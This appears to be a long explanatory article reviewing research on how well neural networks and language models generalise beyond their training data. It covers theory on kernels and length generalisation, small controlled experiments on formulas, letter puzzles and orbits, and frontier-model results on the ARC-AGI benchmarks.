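A network can also extrapolate on a curved problem if its designers build in the curved part. For example, a two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well. (A four-layer version did not, since repeated squaring produces higher powers.) A more useful case is finding the shortest route between towns. The classic method for this, the Bellman-Ford algorithm, repeats one step:

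shortest distance to u in k roads = minimum over neighbours v of (shortest distance to v in k − 1 roads + length of the road from v to u).

The only non-linear operation here is taking the minimum. Xu and colleagues used graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points, and built the minimum into some of them so that the learned part only had to add two numbers. The networks with the built-in minimum gave good answers for maps with sizes, layouts and road lengths that were not in the training data, while networks that added up the values from all neighbours did much worse.

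For bodies moving under gravity, the researchers changed the inputs instead. They replaced blank entries with a quantity from Newton's law: the mass of the other body times its displacement, divided by the cube of the distance. The network already had the masses and positions, so this added no information, but it made predictions for unseen masses and distances more accurate.

In each of these cases, someone who already understood the problem supplied the missing piece. Needing such a person would be a serious restriction in a field nobody understands, but less so in bridge design, where engineers know the relevant physics. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on broad data may also teach a network useful non-linear features, though they did not prove it. Their straight-line theorem does not cover language models, which also multiply signals together.

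### A network as a weighted sum of its examples

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, proved a result that seems to support the critics more directly. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, considered gradient descent, the usual way of training a network by small adjustments. An adjustment for one training example also changes the output for any other input x. The change is large if the two outputs depend on the parameters in similar ways. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

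output at x = initial output at x + Σ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. The kernel K(x, xᵢ) measures how similarly the outputs at x and xᵢ respond to the parameters over the course of training, and the weight aᵢ reflects how much error there was to correct on example i. Domingos concluded that a network in effect stores its training examples and matches new inputs against them. He thought this helped to explain why performance can fall quickly as inputs move away from the nearest example.

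His proof assumed infinitely small training steps. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (2023) gives an exact formula for steps of ordinary size. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* extends the approximate formula to the randomised training methods that developers use. However, its proof requires smoother units than ReLU, and the extended formula describes the average output over many training runs.

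The weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so a network is not confined to mixtures of its training outputs. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, point out that the weights can be negative and show that the formula is exact for linear regression, which can extend a straight line indefinitely. For example, if the model y = wx starts with w = 0 and is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 2, training moves w to 2, so the output at x = 10 is 20. In Domingos's formula, the whole 20 comes from that one example, whose output was 2.

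The formula also does not specify which inputs count as similar. Two inputs can be far apart and still have a large K, and Domingos gives the peaks of a sine wave as an example. He also notes that the weights depend on the new input, unlike those in an ordinary kernel machine, the older kind of model he compares networks to. In a language model, the weighted sum gives scores for the next word, and a text made by choosing one word after another from such scores need not be a mixture of existing texts in any useful sense.

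Courtois and colleagues tested this on a task with a known solution. The input is a row of 128 zeros and ones, and the output at each position is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd. They trained a network whose structure suited this rule on 10,000 rows with ten ones each. Its error on rows with twenty ones was about 10⁻⁷, so it had learned the rule. But when they changed the structure slightly, training no longer found the rule, and a version with many more parameters had an error of about 10⁻² on rows with twenty ones. Even the successful structure had to be at least four times as wide as the rule requires.

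Courtois and colleagues still agree with Domingos about complicated tasks. When they trained a large image network to fill in the outlines of shapes, it was almost perfect on familiar kinds of shape but failed badly on a more intricate one. But gradient descent produced both the network that learned the rule and the ones that didn't, so we can't use Domingos's formula to predict which networks will extrapolate.

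### From short problems to long ones

Length generalisation means learning from short problems and then solving longer ones of the same kind. Most of the theory concerns transformers, the type of network used in current language models. In a transformer, a mechanism called attention lets each position in a text draw information from other positions.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 experiment in which models trained to add 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, whether they had 50 million parameters or 3 billion. Models trained on 30-digit numbers, however, could add 60-digit ones, and beyond a certain point extra examples made little difference. The length of the training problems thus mattered more than the size of the model or the number of examples.

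Theorists use C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts, to describe which tasks a transformer can extend to any length. For instance, a program can check brackets nested up to four deep by requiring that the opening brackets so far outnumber the closing ones by 0 to 4 at every point, and that the totals match at the end. Yang and colleagues recount a 2025 proof that transformers generalise to all lengths on exactly the tasks C-RASP can express, if an idealised procedure selects the transformer.

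That procedure favors simpler transformers. In the version used in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026), it selects a transformer that is right on every input up to the training length and has a parameter penalty close to the minimum. The paper proves that transformers selected this way can succeed on inputs arbitrarily longer than those in training, but it also constructs a case in which they keep failing as the training length grows.

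For any given program size, some finite length of training problem is enough. But Yang and colleagues proved that, for transformers with two or more layers, no general method can calculate a sufficient length, even given a limit on the size of the program to be learned. Their proof turns equations in whole numbers into C-RASP programs, so that a program accepts some string exactly when its equation has a solution. A method for calculating a sufficient training length could therefore be used to decide which equations have solutions, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do that.

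The outlook is better for transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of digits, as real computers do. Yang and colleagues proved that for these transformers, training strings of a length exponential in the size of the program are enough, and that in the worst case at least one string that long is necessary. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) also shows that if two such transformers agree on all strings up to a certain length, they agree on strings of every length. A learned transformer that matches the correct one up to that length is therefore correct on all longer strings too.

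These guarantees require every possible string up to the given length. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ strings of up to 50 symbols. The impossibility result concerns perfect learning in the worst case, and particular tasks can be much easier. For example, fairly short strings are enough to learn, with a one-layer program, whether a string has more a's than b's.

### How written steps shorten the leap

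A model might be trained to follow lists of five instructions, such as "forward 3" or "back 1", on a clock with six hours, and then be given a list of a thousand. If it must name the final hour at once, the problem is very unfamiliar. Writing down the hour after each instruction splits the problem into a thousand small steps. In one step, for example, the hand might move forward 3 from 4 and end at 1. The model has met steps just like that in training.

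Written steps also allow more computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so without written steps it can perform only a fixed number of operations in a row, however long the problem is. Theorists have shown that this limit rules out some step-by-step tasks, assuming a widely believed but unproven conjecture about circuits. When the model writes out intermediate results, each new step can build on the last.

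*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proved that gradient descent can find such a method. The proof covers a one-layer transformer and tasks like the clock, in which a series of actions changes a state. When the actions are clock-like, a model trained on short problems can solve substantially longer ones, but when they shuffle several objects, it can handle only problems longer by a constant factor.

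The difference comes from how well the model learns to focus its attention. At each step, it must pick out the latest result and the next instruction from everything written so far. On the clock, exactly one move leads from any hour to any other, so training teaches the model to focus sharply on the right lines. But with five objects, 24 shuffles move the first object to third place. This ambiguity leaves some attention on irrelevant lines, and longer problems contain more such lines.

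Huang and colleagues then had the model train on its own solutions. They proved that after learning from its own written work on problems of one length, it could solve problems twice as long. Repeating this let it solve problems up to the longest their setup allowed, without anyone supplying worked solutions to the longer problems. In this setting at least, further training did help the model solve longer problems, contrary to the premise that it would not help.

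Long chains of steps are still error-prone. If each step is right 99.9% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of a thousand steps is entirely right only 37% of the time, unless something catches the mistakes. The clock problem is also easier than planning because it comes with instructions. A planner has to choose the steps, and may choose a bad route even if it carries out every step correctly.

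### A statistical theory for language models

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposed a general theory of how language models handle text they have never seen. The researchers consider all models of a given type that make identical predictions on the training texts, and ask how much their next-word predictions can differ after an unseen text. If the predictions never differ, they call the type "extrapolable".

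This definition measures agreement, not truth, so a collection that contains only one model is extrapolable, however bad the model is. But the definition does capture the problem of the many curves through three points, because it depends on whether the training data leave any choice open.

To reduce the disagreement, Cen and colleagues randomly alter the text before the model predicts the next word, for example by inserting synonyms. They do this both in training and in use. Two similar texts then often turn into the same altered text, so the model can't treat them very differently. They proved that this limits disagreement on texts close to the training texts, whatever the underlying model.

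Their strongest theorem assumes that for every unseen text there is a training text with exactly the same distribution of random alterations. The model must then give both texts the same prediction, so the disagreement disappears. That is fine if the texts differ only in wording, but if they differ in a "not" that reverses the meaning, the prediction for the unseen text will be just as consistent and probably wrong. The theorem therefore assumes that every new situation is equivalent to an old one in all respects that matter, and critics deny that this is true of new plans and designs.

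Another theorem shows that there is less disagreement overall if the alterations are strong enough and if two underlying models agree on the training texts whenever their altered versions do. For a text of ten words or word pieces, the paper's formula guarantees an improvement only if each one has more than a 95% chance of being randomly replaced. With that much noise, the prediction would hardly depend on the text.

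In practice, Cen and colleagues used milder alterations, which helped on small models. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and scored how closely its output resembled human writing, on a scale up to 1. The score rose from 0.44 to 0.56 on general web pages and from 0.11 to 0.13 on story prompts, which are less like an encyclopedia. The second difference could be chance. *Learning Perturbations to Extrapolate Your LLM* (Cen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lets the model learn which alterations to make and reports further gains on text unlike the training data. The paper's theorems show that the parameter estimates converge as the training data grow, under standard assumptions about smoothness, but do not show that predictions on unfamiliar text are correct.

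### What theory leaves to experiment

Some systems can provably give reliable answers far from their training examples. But no learner can do well on every conceivable problem, and no general formula can give the amount of training that makes a transformer correct at all lengths. Some kinds of system also fail on particular problems, such as a plain ReLU network, which cannot follow a parabola far beyond its data.

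In each of those proofs, the mathematician knows the true rule and can check that the learner's inductive bias suits it. Nobody has a comparable description of the rules behind a good factory layout or a new drug, or of the bias that a frontier model has picked up from trillions of words and many rounds of reinforcement learning. Whether the model's bias suits those rules therefore has to be tested empirically.

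## What happens when researchers know exactly what a model was trained on?

Outsiders can't check how closely a frontier model's training data resembles a given problem, so several research groups have trained models only on data they generated themselves. This lets them measure how far a test question is from the nearest training example, and change one feature of the data to see the effect. The drawback is that the tasks are small and artificial.

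### Finding formulas of unfamiliar kinds

Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, trained small transformers to find a formula from its values. They generated every formula that combines one variable, x, with up to six operations. The available operations were addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and five functions such as sine and square root. They then removed duplicates and formulas without usable values, which left about 7 million. A model received 1,000 input-output pairs and had to write a formula that reproduced all of them.

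Formulas can resemble each other in their graphs or in how they are built. For positive x, x × x and exp(log(x) + log(x)) have the same graph but are built differently, while x + sin(x) and x × sin(x) are built alike but have different graphs. The researchers measured both kinds of similarity. They then made three training sets of a million formulas each, one with widely varied graphs, one with widely varied structures, and one with both. The test formulas were always new. The table shows the share that each model solved on its first attempt.

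| Training set | Test: varied graphs | Test: varied structures | Test: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied graphs | 30.5% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
| Varied structures | 13.2% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Both | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

The model trained on varied graphs did best on varied-graph problems but scored only about 10% on the other tests. The model trained on both varied graphs and varied structures scored about 19% on every test, and did slightly better on the structure test than the model trained only on varied structures. The training sets were the same size, so the difference came from the choice of examples. However, the model trained on both solved far fewer varied-graph problems than the model trained specifically on them.

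In that experiment, the training and test sets drew on the same range of formulas and differed only in how common each kind was. For a harder test, Voigt and colleagues trained on the 80% of formulas nearest the centre of the collection and tested on the outer 20%. When the outer formulas had unfamiliar graphs, the success rate was 13.1% both inside and outside the training region. When they had unfamiliar structures, it fell from 18.8% inside to 13.0% outside, a relative drop of about 30%. Some of that drop may have occurred because the outer formulas are harder, for example if they are longer.

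The models could therefore produce curves unlike any in their training data, as long as the formulas were built in familiar ways. The researchers call this fuzzy retrieval from known examples, partly because the unfamiliar problems that the models solved in the first experiment tended to be closer to training examples than the ones they failed. Bonnasse-Gahot found something similar in image classifiers. But retrieval is an awkward description of a model that does equally well on graphs outside its training region.

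More computation helped in every setting, though each equal gain required multiplying the computation by the same factor. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar structures widened as the models grew. This supports the premise that scale doesn't remove the limit, at least for models of two to eight layers that must write their answer without intermediate steps. Allowing ten attempts raised the generalist's success on its own kind of test from 19% to 47%, so the model often assigned the right formula a reasonable probability without ranking it first.

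### Written steps that follow the wrong pattern

In theory, writing out intermediate steps should help with unfamiliar problems. Zhao, Tan and colleagues tested this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), using two operations on strings of letters. A shift replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A rotation moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each question contains a string and two operations, and the model writes the result of the first operation before its answer.

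On four-letter strings, the models were always right about pairs of operations in their training data. The researchers then trained a model on three of the four possible pairs and tested it on the fourth, two rotations in a row. It got 0.01% of the answers right. Its first step was always correct, but its second was almost always wrong.

The training data suggest why. Every training question that began with a rotation continued with a shift, so "after a rotation, do a shift" fitted the examples just as well as "do what the question says". This is the same trouble that Marcus's networks had with even numbers. One model, trained only on a shift followed by a rotation, made this kind of mistake visibly. Asked to shift HUSP twice, it correctly wrote UHFC, then labelled the next step a rotation and answered HFCU. (Two shifts of 13 places lead back to HUSP.)

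That training also led the model to reach right answers through wrong intermediate steps. When the question asked for a rotation followed by a shift, the model still did the shift first. Its intermediate string was therefore always wrong, but its final answer was always right because the order of these two operations does not affect the result. Someone who checked only the final answers would have concluded that the model could handle the new order.

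Models trained only on four-letter strings also got every answer wrong on strings of two, three, five or six letters. One of them answered a five-letter question with four letters. Training on text of mixed lengths helped. The pattern was the same in models ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters.

Zhao and colleagues also further trained two existing language models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on these puzzles. Both then answered every two-step question correctly but almost no one-step or three-step questions. On the pair of operations left out of training, LLaMA got 8.5% right and Qwen 0.01%. Slight random changes to the questions, at a noise level of 5%, lowered LLaMA's accuracy from 100% to 32% and Qwen's from 100% to 10%.

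The results show that a written chain of thought can be fluent and wrong, but several of the tests can't support the researchers' broader conclusion that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution. In the most extreme tests, the question included the name of an operation that had never appeared in training. A model trained from scratch has no way to know what that name means, and a person in the same position would also score 0%. The researchers tested LLaMA and Qwen after 24,000 rounds of training on a single template, and that training may itself have made the models rigid.

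Adding a few examples of the missing kind of question also repaired the failure. Accuracy rose quickly when these examples made up about 0.015% of the additional training data, a share equivalent to about 70 of all possible four-letter strings. Zhao and colleagues regard such repairs as patches that slightly enlarge the familiar region. They may be right, but so few examples could hardly teach an operation from nothing. More likely, the model could already perform most of the operation and needed evidence about which rule was intended.

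The paper also offers a mathematical argument. It proves that, with high probability,

error on test questions ≤ error on training questions + 2BΔ + a term for sampling error,

where B is the largest possible error and Δ measures how different the two distributions are, from 0 to 1. This is an upper limit, so it permits large errors without implying that they occur. If the training and test sets can have no question in common, Δ is 1 and the limit is above B, which is the largest possible error anyway. The theorem then gives no information about whether the model will succeed.

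### Pictures assembled from patches

Diffusion models, a type of image generator, learn to remove random noise added to training pictures. They create pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in stages. A model that learned the ideal noise-removal rule for its training set could produce only copies of the training pictures. Real models produce new pictures, so they must be failing to learn that rule in a way that lets them do so.

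*An Analytic Theory of Creativity in Convolutional Diffusion Models* (2024), by Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, explains how these models can produce pictures unlike any they were trained on. Convolutional networks calculate each pixel from its surroundings and use the same rule everywhere in the picture. Kamb and Ganguli calculated the best possible noise-removal rule for a network with those two restrictions. This rule makes each small patch more like similar patches anywhere in the training pictures, and different patches can follow different pictures. The result is a mosaic of pieces that resemble parts of the training pictures and fit their neighbours. The number of possible mosaics grows exponentially with the number of patches, so most of them resemble no training picture as a whole.

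The formula uses the training pictures but no trained network, so the researchers could compare its predictions with the output of real networks that started from the same noise. For small pictures of digits, clothes and everyday objects, the typical match was about 0.9 or better, where 1 is perfect. For networks with attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture, it was about 0.77.

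The theory also explains why generated pictures can have extra fingers and limbs, a well-known flaw. A model can make every patch of a hand look right without keeping track of the number of fingers. These models can produce an enormous number of new pictures by recombining pieces, but a design often has to meet requirements as a whole. A bridge, for example, has to carry its load, and fitting neighbouring pieces together does not ensure that it will.

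### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict well in new cases without learning the law behind them. Kepler described the orbits of planets as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by a law of gravity that applies far beyond planets. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. On solar systems that were not in the training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how much of the variation in a quantity a prediction captures, and 1 is perfect.)

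The researchers then trained the model further to predict the strength of the force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton, this is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A computer search looked for the formula that best described the model's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. As a control, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the search then recovered Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

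A transformer trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello almost always chose a legal next move. When researchers trained a different type of model to draw the board, it got squares wrong, but the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The model had learned as much about the board as its original task required. Such partial knowledge can still help with a new task. When trained to say which colour had more pieces, the transformer that had learned from moves reached 96% accuracy, against 75% for one without that earlier training.

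Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to the way the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated every interval as a separate word, so at the start of training the model represented neighbouring intervals no more similarly than distant ones. Even after training, a simple readout could recover the coordinates from the model with an R² of only 0.86, and a model without accurate positions can't work out distances.

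Liu and colleagues instead gave their models coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added small errors to the inputs during training, so that the models learned to recover from their own mistakes. Then they varied how many past positions a model could use. Over a short time step Δt, Newtonian motion approximately follows

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt².

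A model given only the last two positions can compute the first two terms with simple arithmetic, so it only has to learn the acceleration, which for a planet of fixed mass is proportional to the force. A simple readout recovered the force from such a model with an R² of about 0.999. A model given 100 past positions instead represented the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, and the force less exactly, with an R² of about 0.9. It also predicted orbits better than the two-position model, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors.

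So the transformer could represent Newton's force, but the training task did little to encourage this. The researchers limited the model to two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law. A scientist studying an unexplained phenomenon would not have that knowledge. Reading the force out of the model also shows only that it is present, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether their model could use it for a new purpose. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian version would handle truly unfamiliar situations better.

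### When training leads to a general rule

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, whose 2017 experiment Marcus cited against neural networks, got a much better result in 2023 by changing the training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, they trained a small transformer on a long series of miniature languages. Each had made-up words that stood for coloured circles or for operations on them. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, then "wif fep" should mean three of whatever "wif" means. The meanings changed with every language, so the network had to work them out from the examples it was given instead of memorising them.

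On new languages, the network gave the answer the rules required about 82% of the time, compared with about 81% for people. It was also almost perfect on an older test that used a familiar verb in new commands. But it got every command wrong when the required output was longer than those in training. Training had taught it how to combine words in new ways, but not how to extend the combinations indefinitely.

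Later work looked for the mechanism inside such networks. In 2025, Yukang Yang and colleagues found parts of large pretrained language models that represent a word's role in a pattern instead of the word itself. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, investigated what kind of training produces them. They gave their models, which had roughly 90 million parameters, three arbitrary words in the pattern ABA or ABB, such as "cup tree tree", followed by two new words, such as "lamp road". The model had to complete the second group in the same pattern, in this case with "road".

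In the strictest version, half the words appeared only as A during training and the other half only as B. A model could then answer the training questions without comparing any words, by copying the last word whenever the third came from the B half. The researchers swapped the halves for the test, so this shortcut gave wrong answers. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 words failed, but those trained with much larger vocabularies still answered correctly. They did so even though no test question could have occurred in training, which makes Δ in Zhao and colleagues' theorem equal to 1.

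Li and Webb also tested whether the models used the rule internally. They altered a model's activity at the third word by replacing the average for one pattern with the average for the other, then counted how often the answer switched to fit the other pattern. The answer almost never switched in models trained on 200 different questions, but always did in those trained on 100,000. The rate was 5% with a vocabulary of 100 words and close to 100% with 500 or more. With 100 words, training on ten patterns instead of two raised the rate from 5% to 95%, although the ten patterns were also longer, which may have contributed.

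The type of network mattered less than the data. A plain network without attention also reached 100%, though it took about twice as long to train. More training also helped, since models with small vocabularies began to use the rule long after they had mastered their training task by other means. A bigger model was not always better. With a vocabulary of 50 words, a transformer with half a million parameters used the rule as soon as it mastered the task, while one with 86 million first learned a statistical shortcut.

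### Why variety helps

In most of these experiments, a narrower rule fit the training data as well as the general one did, and the experiments differed in which rule the model learned.

| Training data | General rule | Narrower rule that also fits | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues: rotations always followed by shifts | Do what the question says | After a rotation, do a shift | Narrower |
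| Zhao and colleagues: only four-letter strings | Keep the string's length | Write four letters | Narrower |
| Liu and colleagues: orbits, with 100 past positions | Calculate the force | Continue the ellipse | Mostly narrower |
| Li and Webb: 100 words, each in one role | Compare the words | Remember each word's role | Narrower |
| Li and Webb: thousands of words, each in one role | Compare the words | Remember each word's role | General |

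In the last two rows, the narrower rule still fits perfectly, so the larger vocabulary did not rule it out. But the larger vocabulary made that rule take more work, since a model would have to store the roles of thousands of words, while comparing words takes the same work for any vocabulary. This agrees with the preference for simple rules that Goldblum and colleagues found in neural networks. Variety in the data seems to help by making the general rule the simplest one that works. On orbits, by contrast, continuing the ellipse gave more accurate predictions than using the force, so training would not be expected to favour the force.

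Most of the successes involved known parts in new arrangements, such as familiar words in reversed roles or familiar operations that produced an unfamiliar graph. Entirely new parts caused much more trouble. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on strings of the letters A to M and tested it on N to Z, it produced an intermediate string of letters from A to M. Greater length and unfamiliar structure also hurt performance, even when all the parts were known. A model can still handle a new part if the question explains it. Every language in Lake and Baroni's test had unfamiliar meanings, and the network could use them because the examples showed what they were.

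This suggests a more precise version of the premise that learned systems are reliable only near their data. A model may solve a new problem that, as a whole, is far from every training example if its training was varied enough to teach a rule that covers the problem. If the training data was narrow, a model can fail even on a problem that looks almost identical to its examples. But none of the successful models had to invent a kind of rule missing from its training. Li and Webb's models, for instance, chose between patterns they had already learned.

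### From small models to frontier models

Zhao and colleagues made their models almost 50,000 times larger, which did not help, but they kept the training data equally narrow. If the data contain only three of four possible pairs of operations, adding parameters can't provide information about what the fourth should do. Developers of frontier models have increased the variety of data along with model size, and Li and Webb's results imply that variety matters more than size. The failure of a large model trained on narrow data is therefore weak evidence that scaling fails in general.

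Frontier models also work differently from the models in these studies. Voigt and colleagues did not let their models write intermediate steps. The models in Zhao's study wrote them in a fixed format and lacked the trial-and-error training that teaches current models to notice mistakes and start again. None of the models could run a program to check its answer, though a program could easily have checked the formulas and the letter puzzles.

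It is no easier to generalize from the successes. Five hundred words were enough for a choice between two patterns, but nobody knows how many factory layouts or drug trials a model would need before the general rule became simpler than the shortcuts. A frontier model's training data may include almost everything ever written and still contain only a few dozen examples of some rare kind of engineering failure. In that field, the model might be closer to the one with 100 words. Li and Webb add that their small models reproduced only part of the mechanism found in large ones. The small models developed the parts that infer a rule from an example, but applied the rule differently.

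Voigt and colleagues suggest that commercial models often score high on programming tests by interpolating between very dense training data. That would fit their findings, but a study of small models on arithmetic formulas can't establish it for models whose training data nobody outside the companies has examined. The small experiments do show that a model sometimes learns a rule from data that works well outside the training distribution, and that excellent predictions don't guarantee the model has learned such a rule.

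Vafa and colleagues made one direct comparison with large models, using OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet around its sun, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and asked for the missing values. Across five solar systems, most of the predictions were poor. The training text of all three models must have included Newton's law many times, but the question did not say that the numbers were forces, and the models had to write out all 450 values. They may not have recognised that the law applied, or they may have recognised it but made mistakes in the calculations.

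## Can frontier models solve puzzles and make plans of a kind they have not met?

Testers can make it unlikely that a frontier model was trained on anything close to their questions, even if they can't see its training data. Some invent rules that no existing puzzle or game uses. Others disguise the names in a known problem, set ordinary tasks in a programming language that few people use, or keep their questions private. All these methods have weaknesses. A developer may have trained the model on millions of generated puzzles that resemble the invented one, and a rare language may be hard for other reasons. Testers who send private questions to the company that runs the model also reveal them to that company.

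### Puzzles with coloured grids

Each of Chollet's ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) presents a harder set that tests compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. In one puzzle, the solver must crop the picture to a framed rectangle, resize the coloured shapes, and fit each one into the hole of the same shape inside the frame. At least two untrained people solved each puzzle in the test sets, and on the average puzzle 75% of people's attempts succeeded. The common claim that humans can solve all the puzzles is therefore true of people as a group, but not of the average person.

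On the original puzzles, the best scores stayed around 34% until early 2024, even though developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold since 2020. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, scored 76%. It reached 88% with far more computation, at an estimated $20,000 per puzzle.

The best score on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 was 3.0%, which Chollet and colleagues treat as noise. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs these tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the winners of the 2025 public competition reached 24%. The foundation also cites frontier models' progress on ARC-AGI-2 as evidence that these models now excel at reasoning.

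The premise is that neither scale nor further training removes the limit, and this record supports only the part about scale. Making models larger did little for these puzzles. The big gains came after developers trained models to reason before answering and gave them more computation per question.

### Did the models practise on similar puzzles?

The foundation believes that developers' models have trained on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles, "either incidentally or intentionally". A developer can ask a model to write new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat. Millions of puzzles made this way could cover the range of ARC-like puzzles so thoroughly that little about a private puzzle would be new to the model.

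The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The testers gave it a puzzle as an array of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours. Its reasoning matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. So the training data almost certainly included ARC puzzles, but this doesn't show how many there were or how much they raised the score.

This kind of practice differs from memorising answers, because every private puzzle has its own rule. Lake and Baroni's small network also practised on thousands of miniature languages and then handled new ones. A model could likewise learn a general method for small grid puzzles, and it would deserve credit for applying that method to a new rule. But we would learn little from the result about how the model handles a kind of problem that nobody had generated practice material for.

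### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the still grids with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim. In one game, tu93, the player has to find out by experiment how to get through a maze with guards and moving patrols.

The foundation hired designers to invent the games and told them to avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. To check for novelty, it considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. There are 25 public games for demonstration and 110 private ones, which are harder and mostly use different mechanics.

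The score depends on how many actions a player needs:

score for a level = (actions by a typical successful human ÷ actions by the model)²,

with a cap for levels on which the model is much faster than people. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for that level. Later levels count for more, and a level the model doesn't finish counts as zero. The testers stop a model after about five times the human number of actions, so even a model that finished every level at the slowest permitted pace would score about 4%.

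At the release, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. The first level of a five-level game contributes one fifteenth of that game's score, so a player could get about 0.50% by clearing only the first level of four of the test's 55 games at human speed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% by July 2026. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two results, 62.7% and 99.9%, for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

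### Two scores for one model

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes each picture of the game to the model and sends the model's chosen action back. The standard harness is the same for every company's model and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes openly. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

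OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% by the same measure.

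ARC Prize ran Astra both ways on the private games it uses for commercial models, with different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a large gain in a short time.

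The bottom row of the table is puzzling. The score rose by more than 60 points, even though the adapter had no hidden reasoning to preserve if the model did none at that setting. Either the better handling of long records matters a great deal, or the setting doesn't switch off all the hidden reasoning.

Whether the adapter gives unfair help depends on what it adds, and it adds no hints about the games. It lets a model keep its earlier reasoning, as human testers could, so the test conditions are more similar. The foundation had earlier tried harnesses that researchers designed around three of the public games. One of these raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it, because the strategy people had put into the harness did not fit that game. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models,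 but the adapter score is more informative about whether a learned system can master an unfamiliar game.

In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the typical successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more trial and error than people, even when they won. It now reports that once a frontier model learns how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

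### How Astra learned the games

Astra invented a compact shorthand for its notes. In one game it wrote "9−=(39,4)" to record where to click for a certain operation, and it listed planned changes in order before making them. ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness where it could write and run programs. For tu93 it wrote a program to find routes through the maze, added rules for combat when it met the guards, and then modelled the patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen.

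This looks like building a theory of the game and correcting it, rather than retrieving a stored solution. Astra may well have learned the method by practicing on similar games, since OpenAI could have generated thousands of them in the six months after the release. ARC Prize's policy is to report systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test, but it can't inspect the training data to check. Even so, the model had to discover the private games' rules while playing. The view that learned systems are reliable only near their training data can be true only if those games count as near it.

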